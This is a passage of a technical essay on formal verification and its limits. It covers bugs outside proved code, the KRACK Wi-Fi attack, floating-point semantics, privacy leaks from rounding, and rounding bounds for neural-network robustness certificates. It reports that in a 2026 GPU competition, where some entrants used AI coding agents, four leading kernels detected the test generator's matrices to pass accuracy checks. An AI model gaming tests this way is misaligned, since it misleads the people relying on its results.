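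One of these concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server may receive the same request twice. If the server carries out "add one to the counter" both times, the total will be wrong. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency didn't include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

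The other bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program checked that a post announcing a new photo was not empty, but it had just established that the post contained the word "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. It should have checked that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo.

A missing property had much wider consequences in WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi traffic. A client, such as a phone, and an access point, such as a router, begin with a four-message handshake that gives them a fresh encryption key. When the client receives the third message, it installs the key and sets a counter to zero. It then encrypts each packet using the key and the counter's current value, called a nonce, and increases the counter by one.

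The nonce must never repeat under the same key. Roughly speaking, the key and the nonce determine a string of bits S, and the client encrypts a message P as P ⊕ S, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the client encrypts two messages with the same S, then

(P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

The secret string cancels, so an attacker who knows or can guess one message can work out the other.

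In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to make a client repeat its nonces. In their key reinstallation attack, known as KRACK, the attacker sits between the client and the access point and blocks the client's final handshake message. The access point gets no reply to its third message, so it sends that message again. The client then reinstalls the key and resets its nonce counter to zero, so it may reuse nonces with which it has already encrypted packets.

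The attack contradicted no existing proof. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. The attacker never learns the key, so the first result still holds. The second depends on the client never reusing a nonce. The handshake proof couldn't guarantee this because its model didn't include installing the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), blames the fact that people had studied each part closely but not the connection between them.

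Fixing the protocol without a better model was difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the same two researchers found attacks that bypassed both. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It includes key installation, repeated messages and a power-saving mode, and it allows the attacker to exploit a repeated nonce, whereas earlier models of this kind usually assumed perfect encryption. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both devices. Their proof covers the protocol's design, so the software on a particular phone could still contain mistakes.

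### Environments that behave differently from the model

Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the shim layer, their term for the code that connects the verified part of a system to the network and the operating system. Five of these involved communication, three involved writing to disk or recovering from it, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

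Chapar's consistency bug shows how a true theorem can fail to protect users. The proof assumes a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose a user sets a value to "NA" and then changes it to "Request". If the network delivers the first update again, the server reapplies it and restores "NA". Another user can then read a reply to the request without being able to see the request, which the proof was supposed to rule out. Chapar's developers correctly responded that the guarantee holds whenever the network has the properties in their model, but the program they supplied did not provide such a network.

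Verdi's shim layer had a similar bug in how it handled disks. After every 1,000 operations, the server saved a complete copy of its data, but it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

Hardware can also differ from its model in ways that code can't easily correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification describes. The paper stated that the proof assumed the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work checked the compiled kernel against the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Another proof showed that a suitably configured seL4 prevents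 programs from leaking information to one another through the data that the kernel stores.

That result doesn't cover leaks through timing, because the model has no clock and treats slow and fast memory accesses as the same event. Two programs on one processor typically share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When one program uses the cache, it can push out some of the other's data. The other program can time its own memory accesses and see which have become slow. If the first program's use of the cache depends on a secret, the other can then infer something about that secret.

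Cock and colleagues (2014) measured two timing channels in *The Last Mile*, using about 2,000 hours of observations on seL4. They also tested several defences on a range of processors. The defences worked well on older chips but less well on newer ones, some of which had additional channels. Although the kernel was verified, the researchers had to measure timing leaks by experiment, and the results depended on the hardware.

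### Code that the proof doesn't cover

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation stages preserve the meaning of a program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. Each program has only one correct result, so if it prints different answers when built with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

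One CompCert failure involved the expression −1 <= (1 && x), which should evaluate to 1 because the part in brackets is either 0 or 1. CompCert returned 0, as it would if it treated −1 as the unsigned 32-bit number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which prepared the source code for the verified stages but was not covered by the proof.

The researchers traced two more bugs to CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the 16-bit field for it can't hold a number below −32,768. The model had no such limit because its developer expected the assembler, which runs next, to reject numbers that didn't fit. The assembler did reject them, so compilation failed instead of producing an incorrect program.

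Verdi's proof and code differed in a less obvious way. Its developers wrote and verified the server in Coq, a proof assistant, and automatically translated it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. One translated function calls itself once for each missing log entry, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the function ran out of stack and crashed the leading server. Coq's mathematical functions don't have a stack, so the proof couldn't rule out this crash.

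### Tools that accept unproved programs

Fonseca and colleagues also found three bugs in the tools around IronFleet's verifier. The most serious was in NuBuild, a program that ran the verifier on each file and read its messages. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed a summary whose error count did not include the crash, then reported the crash in a second message. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted the file and built the program, even if the program contained a plainly false statement.

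The prover in the IronFleet distribution crashed because the developers had packaged the 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. A second bug kept the crash from being reported, so someone could install the tools, try to verify a program and see no error, although the prover had never run. A third bug caused the verifier to report success if the user interrupted it.

None of these mistakes involved logical reasoning, so a user would have received a false answer even if the verifier's core had been flawless.

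### What verification prevented

These cases support Smith's argument that a proof can't show that its model matches the world. But the failures were concentrated outside the proved parts, so they don't show that verification is useless. Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, which are hard to program, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were protocol errors. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. However, IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three verified systems, also had no bugs in its shim layer.

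The CompCert results are stronger because Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on all the compilers. They found bugs in the middle end (the stages that optimise a program) of every compiler except CompCert. CompCert's main developer also extended the verified portion to cover some of the rules behind the front-end bugs. The researchers then tested the development version for about six CPU-years and found no case where it generated wrong code. However, Csmith did not generate floating-point code, so these tests provide no evidence about how CompCert handles it.

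Fonseca and colleagues explain this reliability as a form of redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to make ordinary software fail, but a verified component fails only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides the first. Unverified code at the edge of the system lacks this protection.

An explicit list of assumptions also reduces the amount of testing needed. The code at the boundary of the three systems was usually a few hundred lines, so Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unproved parts and concentrates on this boundary. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors from the operating system. To test a specification, it deletes pieces of the program and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, this suggests that the specification doesn't require the deleted pieces. The toolkit detected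 13 of the 16 bugs.

This approach works only if someone has noticed the assumption. The seL4 team knew that their model omitted time, so others could measure the effect. Nobody had listed "the client installs each key only once" as a condition of WPA2's security, so testers had no reason to examine it. Real arithmetic was also a mostly unlisted assumption in neural network verification until VNN-LIB 2.0.

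### Guarantees about AI systems in the world

The argument between Fetzer and his critics has returned over "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers provide a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a proof that the system meets the specification relative to that model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs concern symbols, while the dangers arise in physical and social systems that nobody can model accurately enough. Supporters reply that the guarantee is openly conditional and that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow a range of behaviour wide enough to include what really happens, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler system if observations fall outside that range. This answers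 the objection that a useful model must be perfect, but someone still has to show by observation that the range is wide enough and that the monitor will react in time.

The gap between model and reality is much smaller for a robustness certificate. The certificate concerns only the numbers that enter and leave a network, so it needs no model of people or physics, and in many environments a public standard defines the arithmetic in between. A verifier can use the supporters' strategy by allowing a range around each exact result that is wide enough to contain the rounded one. Engineers still have to test whether a particular machine follows the standard, but they can do so far more directly than they can test a model of society.

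## How has verified numerical software closed the gap between real numbers and machine arithmetic?

Researchers who verify numerical programs faced the gap between real and machine arithmetic years before anyone certified a neural network, and they closed most of it in several projects. Although their programs ran on ordinary processors that followed a public standard, IEEE 754, it was hard to determine which computation a program would perform.

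### One source program, several computations

*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) collects cases where the same C program gave different answers on hardware that complied with the standard. Many involved the x87, the floating-point unit of older Intel processors. Its registers hold 80-bit numbers, with 64 significant bits and a wider exponent range than float64. The compiler leaves some intermediate results in these registers and moves others to memory, where they are rounded to float64.

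One of his programs squares 10³⁰⁸ and divides the result by 10³⁰⁸. The square is too large for float64 but fits in a register. With optimisation, the compiler gcc kept the square in a register and the program printed 10³⁰⁸. Without optimisation, gcc stored the square in memory and the program printed infinity. In a similar program, adding a line to print the intermediate value changed the answer to infinity, so a programmer who adds such a line to investigate a fault can make the fault disappear.

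Storing the value also rounds it a second time, which can change the result even when nothing overflows. In decimal, rounding 1.49 to one place gives 1.5, and rounding that to a whole number gives 2, although 1.49 is closer to 1. Monniaux describes a user who reported a bug in the programming language Objective Caml because a program gave slightly different results in its two execution modes. One mode used the x87 and rounded twice, while the other used Intel's newer SSE unit and rounded once.

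Compilers and libraries add further variation. By default, Intel's compiler split a sum into even-numbered and odd-numbered terms so that it could add two at a time, a reordering that the C standard forbids. IEEE 754 didn't specify the sine function, and for one large input two common systems returned values about 11% apart.

Monniaux describes three ways to give such programs a definite meaning. A verifier can assume that each operation in the source code rounds once to its declared format, but this is false on the x87. It can instead analyse the compiled machine code, or allow for every result that the compiler and hardware might produce.

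### Proving that a processor divides correctly

In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly because a table it used was missing entries. It computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, and Intel set aside $475 million to cover the cost. John Harrison later verified floating-point algorithms at Intel with HOL Light, a proof assistant, and surveyed the work in *Floating-Point Verification Using Theorem Proving* (2006). The algorithms included division on the Itanium processor, which had no division circuit, so software started from a rough reciprocal and refined it with fused multiply-adds.

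The theorem to prove was that the final result equals the exact quotient, correctly rounded. Rounding a sufficiently good approximation gives the same result as rounding the exact quotient. Suppose a and b have p-bit significands, and both b and the quotient a/b lie between 1 and 2. Rounding the approximation can give the wrong result only if the approximation and the true quotient fall on opposite sides of a midpoint m between two neighbouring floating-point numbers.

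The quotient can never equal m. Written as a whole number times a power of two, m has an odd (p + 1)-bit significand, which is too large to divide the significand of a. So a and b·m are different numbers. Both are multiples of 2^−(2p−1), so they differ by at least that much. Dividing by b, which is less than 2, gives

|a/b − m| > 2^(−2p).

The result is correct if the value that the last instruction rounds is within 2^(−2p) of the true quotient. The remaining work is to bound the error of each refinement step and to check exceptional cases such as overflow.

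Other floating-point proofs assume that each operation produces one correctly rounded result, and a proof like this justifies that assumption. It doesn't establish which operations a compiler will generate.

### A compiler that preserves rounding

Boldo, Jourdan and colleagues (2015), in *Verified Compilation of Floating-Point Computations*, extended the correctness proof of CompCert, the verified C compiler from the previous section, to floating-point arithmetic. The proof required a precise definition of that arithmetic in the Coq proof assistant (now Rocq), so they extended Flocq, a library of definitions and theorems about rounding in any base and precision, to cover IEEE 754.

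CompCert's rules for C require each floating-point operation to round once, to its declared format. On Intel processors, the compiler does this by using the SSE unit. CompCert's proof shows that the compiled program computes the same values as the source program under these rules, which makes the first of Monniaux's three assumptions true.

This limits what the compiler may optimise. It can replace x × 2 with x + x, because both have the same exact value and so round to the same number. It can't replace x + 0 with x, because IEEE 754 has two zeros and (−0) + 0 gives +0. It also can't regroup a sum or merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once, although both changes often make programs faster. The proof guarantees that compilation doesn't change the rounding errors, but not that those errors are small.

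### Separate bounds for method and rounding

Showing that a program's errors are small requires comparing its output with the mathematical answer. Boldo, Clément and colleagues did this for a C program that simulates a wave travelling in one dimension. They presented the proof in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) and explained it to people in scientific computing in *Trusting Computations* (2012).

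The program replaces continuous space and time with a grid and computes the wave's height p at point i and time step k from earlier heights:

p(i, k+1) = 2p(i, k) − p(i, k−1) + a·[p(i+1, k) − 2p(i, k) + p(i−1, k)].

The output has two sources of error. The first is that the grid only approximates the continuous equation, so the result would be slightly off even in exact arithmetic. The researchers call this the method error and prove that it shrinks in proportion to Δx² + Δt², where Δx and Δt are the grid spacings. The second is rounding, the difference between the exact values of the grid formula and the values the program computes.

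A simple worst-case analysis of the rounding gives a bound proportional to 2^(k−53) after k steps, which is useless after a few dozen steps. But rounding errors in this program largely cancel. To show this, the researchers gave each step's new error a sign and followed its effect forward. The formula is linear, so an error spreads through the grid in the same way as a wave. The effects of an error made l steps earlier have a total weight of l + 1, and each new error is at most 78 × 2⁻⁵². Adding these up gives a bound on the total rounding error at any point:

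78 × 2⁻⁵² × (1 + 2 + … + (k + 1)) = 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2).

After 1,000 steps, this is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, whereas 2^(k−53) is about 10²⁸⁵.

The bound on each new error requires the computed heights to stay between −2 and 2. The researchers prove this step by step, writing each computed height as the true solution plus the method error plus the rounding error so far. The two theorems are separate, but the proof of the rounding bound uses the bound on the method error. A finer grid reduces the method error but needs more steps and raises the rounding bound, which grows in proportion to 1/Δt².

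The proof has a few acknowledged gaps. One lemma, that the weights are never negative, is proved only on paper. The program's initial values come from functions that the researchers specified but didn't verify. The proof also covers only the source code and assumes that it is compiled correctly. CompCert's later theorem can remove this kind of assumption.

### Allowing for every rounding

The wave proof took a lot of manual work for a short program. Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical C programs such as aircraft flight controls, works automatically but tries to prove something more modest, that the program has no overflows, out-of-bounds array reads or similar errors.

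Monniaux explains that Astrée mostly doesn't track exact bits. For each operation, it allows for any result within the error bounds of the standard model. This allowance can be wide enough to cover, for example, processors that replace subnormals with zero, because the analyser may assume the worst case.

A method Antoine Miné published in 2004 turns a floating-point expression into a linear expression over the real numbers, with intervals that account for rounding errors. The linear expression keeps track of how variables depend on one another. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, plain intervals give x − 0.25x a range from −2.5 to 10, because they treat the two occurrences of x as unrelated. The linear form gives 0.75x plus a tiny error, so the result lies between about 0 and 7.5. Bound propagation for neural networks also uses linear expressions to keep track of dependencies.

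Astrée's caution exposed a bug in a function adapted from a real critical system. The function shifts an angle by whole turns until it lies between −180 and 180 degrees:

result = x − floor((x + 180) / 360) × 360.

Astrée could not prove that the result stayed in this range. Monniaux tried to prove it by hand, failed, and then found a counterexample, where x is the largest float64 number below 180. In exact arithmetic, x + 180 is slightly less than 360, so the floor is 0 and the angle doesn't change. If the program stores x + 180 in memory, the sum rounds to 360, the floor becomes 1, and the function returns a number slightly below −180. A program that uses the angle to look up a value in a table could then read memory before the start of the table.

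Tests had missed the bug because they didn't include the numbers immediately next to 180. Monniaux estimates that a controller running 100,000 times a second would receive this input about once in 4,000 years. A manufacturer that sells hundreds of thousands of units a year could still expect some of them to receive it.

An analyser that allows for more behaviour than a program can have will sometimes raise an alarm about a correct program. If it analyses source code, its guarantee also may not apply when the compiler reorders the arithmetic in ways the language forbids.

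### Linear algebra

Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, so the closest precedent is LAProof, a Coq library of accuracy proofs for linear algebra. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library contains proofs of error bounds for inner products, matrix-vector products and matrix products, including the effect of underflow. LAProof's developers also connected one of these theorems to working C code that multiplies a vector by a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros).

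Murray built the theory of his neural network certifier on LAProof, which gave him machine-checked bounds on the operation each layer performs. LAProof's link to C doesn't extend to his Python program.

### Privacy proofs and the last bits of a number

Differential privacy illustrates what can happen when a proof covers only real numbers and an adversary can see the output. Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding random noise to query answers. It requires that adding or removing one person change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. A standard theorem shows that noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, meets this requirement if its scale is calibrated to the largest effect one person can have on the answer.

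Ilya Mironov showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012) that the usual floating-point implementation breaks the privacy guarantee. Suppose the true answer is either 0 or 1 and the program adds noise in float64. If the answer is 1, an output between 0 and ½ requires noise between −1 and −½. Float64 numbers in that range are multiples of 2⁻⁵³, so the output is also a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. If the answer is 0, the output is the noise itself, which need not be a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ because float64 numbers between 0 and ½ are more closely spaced. An output in this range that is not a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ therefore reveals that the answer was 0. Randomised smoothing fails for a similar reason.

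Mironov's attack worked on all four general-purpose privacy systems then publicly available. His fix, the snapping mechanism, limits the answer to a fixed range, adds carefully computed noise, and removes the revealing bits by rounding the sum to a multiple of a power of two at least as large as the noise scale. He proved the privacy guarantee for the floating-point procedure itself, under stated assumptions about the arithmetic.

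In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2022) later extended the attack to Gaussian noise. They also found that some implementations avoid the problem by drawing whole-number noise but leak information through their running time, which the privacy proof leaves out.

*Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries and How to Fix It* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) showed that rounding can also make one person's effect on a sum larger than assumed. Suppose every record lies between −1 and 2, so one extra record changes the exact sum by at most 2. A float32 program adds 2²³ records of 2, which gives exactly 2²⁴, and then 1,000 records of −0.6. Just below 2²⁴, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1 apart, so each of these records lowers the total by 1, and the result is 2²⁴ − 1,000. With one more record of 2 at the start, the total first reaches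 2²⁴ + 2. The next float32 number down is now 2 away, so adding −0.6 always rounds back to the same total. One person has changed the sum by 1,002, and noise designed to hide a change of 2 is too small to hide that.

### A machine-learning proof over the reals

Certigrad, a system for training machine-learning models, has the same gap between real numbers and machine arithmetic, but with less serious consequences. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes the system, which is written in the proof assistant Lean, and proves that its sampled gradients, which estimate how to adjust a model's parameters, are correct on average. The proof exposed two programming errors in a faster version of the algorithm. Certigrad trained a small image model about as well as TensorFlow, a standard library, and took 7% longer.

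The theorem is about real numbers, but to run the program the researchers replaced every real number with a floating-point one. They acknowledge that this "technically invalidates the specification". They also used Eigen, a fast but unverified library, for the matrix operations. They consider rounding a well-understood problem that others could rule out separately, citing Harrison's work and CompCert's floating-point proof as examples.

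That division of labour is reasonable for training, where each gradient is already a noisy estimate and nobody gains by choosing inputs that round badly. A privacy guarantee, however, has to hold for every output an adversary might examine. A robustness certificate is closer to the privacy case because it has to hold for every input in a region.

### What the successes share, and what a GPU lacks

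| Project | Arithmetic in the proof | What it proves about rounding | Connection to running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel division | IEEE 754 operations | The quotient is correctly rounded | Proof follows the algorithm's own steps |
| CompCert | IEEE 754, one rounding per operation | Compilation doesn't change it | Proof covers the main compilation stages |
| Wave program | IEEE 754 float64 | A bound that grows with k² | Proof covers the C source |
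| Astrée | Any result within an error allowance | Ranges for the program's variables | Analysis covers the C source |
| LAProof | Rounding model with underflow | Bounds for vector and matrix products | One routine linked to C |
| Certigrad | Real numbers | Nothing | Unverified library and floating point |

The projects that closed the gap defined the meaning of the arithmetic before proving anything about a program, then proved a separate theorem about rounding. A verified compiler completes the argument by ensuring that the compiled program preserves the arithmetic the theorem describes. No single project in the table covers all three parts for a large application, but their results can be combined. All three are weaker for a network that runs on a GPU.

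The first problem is that manufacturers don't fully document how tensor cores add the products they compute. Fountoulakis and colleagues describe a formal model that Valpey, Li and colleagues published in 2025. It lets an SMT solver reason about rounding in three generations of NVIDIA tensor cores. Three Lean libraries from 2026 precisely define floating-point formats, including the 8-bit and block-scaled formats that recent hardware uses. But these definitions don't specify the order in which a particular chip adds numbers or how many extra bits it uses to do so.

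Work on theorems about rounding has advanced faster. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has about 182,000 theorems and lemmas, but Fountoulakis and colleagues found only 13 on the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods. They are building a separate library, VSCL, that covers material from all 28 chapters of a standard textbook on rounding error. AI agents write its statements and proofs. Lean checks the proofs, but other agents judge whether each formal statement matches the textbook, and the researchers acknowledge that several of these reviewers can make the same mistake. The error bounds also assume that nothing overflows or underflows, so someone still has to establish that a given GPU program meets these conditions.

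The connection to running code is the weakest part. CompCert compiles C for ordinary processors, not GPUs, and Fountoulakis and colleagues treat the way a GPU compiler reorders and merges operations as a set of assumptions to be recorded in a certificate. Their audit of a 2026 programming competition shows how much can go wrong in turning an algorithm into fast code. Participants, some using AI coding agents, wrote GPU kernels for QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two factors. The winning kernel ran 107 times faster than the competition's baseline, a standard NVIDIA routine.

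All five leading kernels had passed the competition's accuracy tests. The researchers ran them on 1,050 more cases from the same generator, with the same checker. The winner failed 155, and the others failed 46, 327, 3 and 357. The baseline passed every case. Four of the five kernels contained code that detected the generator's test matrices. The kernel with three failures sometimes fell back on a standard QR routine. Its failures came from its own faster methods, and every output that the researchers traced to the fallback passed.

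## Can a verifier bound the rounding error of the deployed network?

No fixed allowance for rounding is large enough for all networks, so a verifier has to compute one for each network it certifies. The calculation starts from a bound on the error of a single sum.

### The error in one sum

A neuron adds up n products, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Under the standard model, rounding multiplies each product by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. Every later addition multiplies its result by another such factor, which affects all the terms already in that result. A term passes through at most n − 1 additions, so it collects at most n factors. Together, these factors differ from 1 by no more than

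γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

The computed sum ŝ therefore satisfies

**|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).**

The full bound has a small extra term for subnormal products, and it holds only if nothing overflows. It covers every order of addition, as well as fused multiply-adds, which round less often. It doesn't cover the Winograd algorithm, which transforms the inputs and weights before multiplying and so computes different products.

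The bound depends on the sum of the absolute values, which can be much larger than the sum. For the sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, the absolute values add up to 2²⁵ + 512. There are no products to round, so each term has at most 513 rounding factors, and the bound is about 513 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 1,026. A verifier that uses it must allow for any result from −514 to 1,538. This range includes the 0 and the 256 that interval arithmetic missed, but it is very wide for a sum whose exact value is 512. Some of that width is unavoidable, because a program that adds the ones to 2²⁴ in groups of three rounds each group up from 3 to 4 and returns 682.

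### Where the bound is useful

For a sum of 1,000 products, the bound on the error, as a multiple of the sum of the absolute products, is:

| Format | All operations in this format, any order | Same, adding in pairs | Float32 additions, then one rounding to this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | not applicable |
| float16 | 0.63 | 0.0054 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 48 | 0.044 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ |

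The bound is small enough to be useful in float32 but gives almost no information in bfloat16. In float16, it is 63% of the sum of the absolute values of the products. Positive and negative terms partly cancel in most neurons, so the float16 bound often can't establish the sign of the result.

A developer who knows more about the deployment environment can use a smaller exponent, because the exponent only has to equal the number of roundings that one term passes through. If the library adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adds those results in pairs, and so on, 1,000 terms need only ten levels of addition. Adding one rounding for the product gives an exponent of 11 instead of 1,000.

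The last column describes a common arrangement with 16-bit inputs and float32 addition. Float32 can hold the product of two float16 numbers exactly, so most of the remaining error comes from the final rounding. The same is true for bfloat16 if the product stays within float32's normal range. These figures assume that each addition follows IEEE 754, but additions on tensor cores don't.

### Widening the bounds inside the verifier

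Some bound-propagation tools account for rounding in the network's execution as they compute bounds. DeepZ does this with error terms, and DeepPoly adds rounding terms for individual operations. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that verified a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds.

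DeepPoly bounds each neuron by a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons. To get a numerical bound, it replaces those neurons with their own linear bounds and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. Each replacement multiplies a matrix of coefficients by a layer's weights. GPUPoly does all of this in interval arithmetic with outward rounding.

That handles the verifier's own rounding. To also allow for the network's rounding, GPUPoly moves both ends of each product outward to the next representable number before adding it to the sum, as Murray explains in an appendix. It makes no further allowance for the additions, because the outward-rounded sums already enclose the network's results if the network performs the same additions in the same format.

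Müller and colleagues also claim that their certificates capture every result possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. Murray assumes the claim about order is true. The widening rule alone doesn't justify it, as the sum of 512 ones shows. If GPUPoly's float32 mode adds the ones first, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴, moving every term outward by one representable number gives the interval from 508 to 517. A network that adds 2²⁴ first, then the ones, then −2²⁴ computes 0, which is far outside that interval.

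FMIPVerify, a tool from 2024, builds rounding into a mixed-integer program. Murray describes its method as an abstraction with real intervals. In an encoding of this kind, an exact equation such as t = x₁ + x₂ becomes

x₁ + x₂ − e ≤ t ≤ x₁ + x₂ + e,

where e is a bound on the rounding error. The solver then searches over all inputs, all ReLU states and all permitted errors at once. For the toy network from the first section, e is 2⁻²², and the minimum margin falls from 1 to about 0.9999995.

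This value of e, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, is smaller than the 10⁻⁶ by which solvers commonly allow a constraint to be violated. A sound tool must therefore also guard against the solver's own errors, for example with the safe bound of Neumaier and Shcherbina. The method also takes a lot of computation. The tests of FMIPVerify used images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

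### Separating sensitivity from rounding

Murray's certifier uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the exact margin can change within the ball, then separately bounds how far rounding can move the computed margin from the exact one.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't also account for rounding error. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + x in float32. At x = 2⁻²⁴, the tie rule rounds the sum to 1. At the next float32 number, which is 2⁻⁴⁷ higher, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The output changes by 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input, although the exact function has a slope of 1. Rounding can make the output jump by 2⁻²³ however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant.

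For each layer ℓ, the certifier computes two numbers that hold for every input x′ within ε of x. The radius r_ℓ bounds the length of the layer's exact output vector. The deviation D_ℓ bounds the distance between that vector and the one the deployed network computes. At the input, r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0, because the deployed network receives x′ exactly. For each ReLU layer,

r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖₂ · r_(ℓ−1) + ‖b_ℓ‖

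D_ℓ = (‖W_ℓ‖₂ + κ‖|W_ℓ|‖₂) · D_(ℓ−1) + κ‖|W_ℓ|‖₂ · r_(ℓ−1) + u‖b_ℓ‖.

|W_ℓ| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The factor κ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1 allows for the n roundings in a sum of n products and one more when the layer adds its bias. We leave out a tiny term for subnormals.

The first part of D_ℓ is the error from earlier layers, which the weights can amplify like any other change in the input. The rest is error that the layer itself introduces, mostly in proportion to the size of its inputs. The ReLU adds no error because it returns either its input or zero. Murray's certifier uses Gram iteration to compute its upper bounds on ‖W_ℓ‖₂ and ‖|W_ℓ|‖₂.

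These formulas fail if anything overflows, so the certifier checks each layer before computing its deviation. The vector that enters layer ℓ in the deployed network has length at most r_(ℓ−1) + D_(ℓ−1). Multiplying this by the length of the longest row of W_ℓ bounds the sum of the absolute products in any neuron. The certifier enlarges that bound to allow for rounding, adds the largest bias, and requires the total to be below the format's largest finite value. It also checks that no single product can overflow. The reasoning isn't circular, because each check uses the deviation from the previous layer, and that layer has already been checked.

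### The final test

Let A be the predicted class and B a competitor, with output weights w_A and w_B and biases b_A and b_B. If r and D are the radius and deviation of the last hidden layer, the computed margin differs from the exact margin by at most

E = (‖w_A − w_B‖ + κ‖|w_A| + |w_B|‖) · D + κ‖|w_A| + |w_B|‖ · r + u(|b_A| + |b_B|),

again without the subnormal term. The absolute values appear because the network rounds the two scores separately, so their errors need not cancel.

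The certifier calculates E twice. E_ball holds for every input within ε of x, while E_ctr holds only at x and comes from the same formulas with ε = 0. As before, m is the exact margin and m̂ is the computed one. For any x′ in the ball,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

≥ m(x) − L·ε − E_ball

≥ m̂(x) − E_ctr − L·ε − E_ball.

The first step moves from the computed margin at x′ to the exact one. The second uses the Lipschitz constant, which is valid only for exact margins. The third returns to the computed margin at x, which the certifier can observe. Murray's certifier therefore accepts x if, for every competing class,

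**m̂(x) > L·ε + E_ctr + E_ball.**

We apply this test to the toy network at the point (1, 0), with a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The output weights are (0, 0) for class A and (1, 1) for class B, and A has a bias of 5. The hidden neurons output 1 and 0, so A scores 5, B scores 1, and the margin is 4. Both ‖W₁‖₂ and ‖|W₁|‖₂ are 2. Each neuron has two inputs, so κ is about 3u.

| Quantity | At the centre | Over the ball |
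|---|---|---|
| r₀ | 1 | 1.5 |
| D₁ = κ · 2 · r₀ | 6u | 9u |
| r₁ = 2 · r₀ | 2 | 3 |
| E = √2 · D₁ + κ · √2 · r₁ + 5u | 22.0u | 30.5u |

In float32, the two errors add up to 52.4u, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. With L = 2√2, the Lipschitz term L·ε is about 1.414. The margin of 4 is larger than the sum of this term and the rounding errors, so the certifier accepts the point. The point passes even in bfloat16, where the rounding allowance is about 0.21. Larger networks are harder to certify because κ grows with layer width and each layer can amplify errors from earlier layers.

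### What the certificate costs

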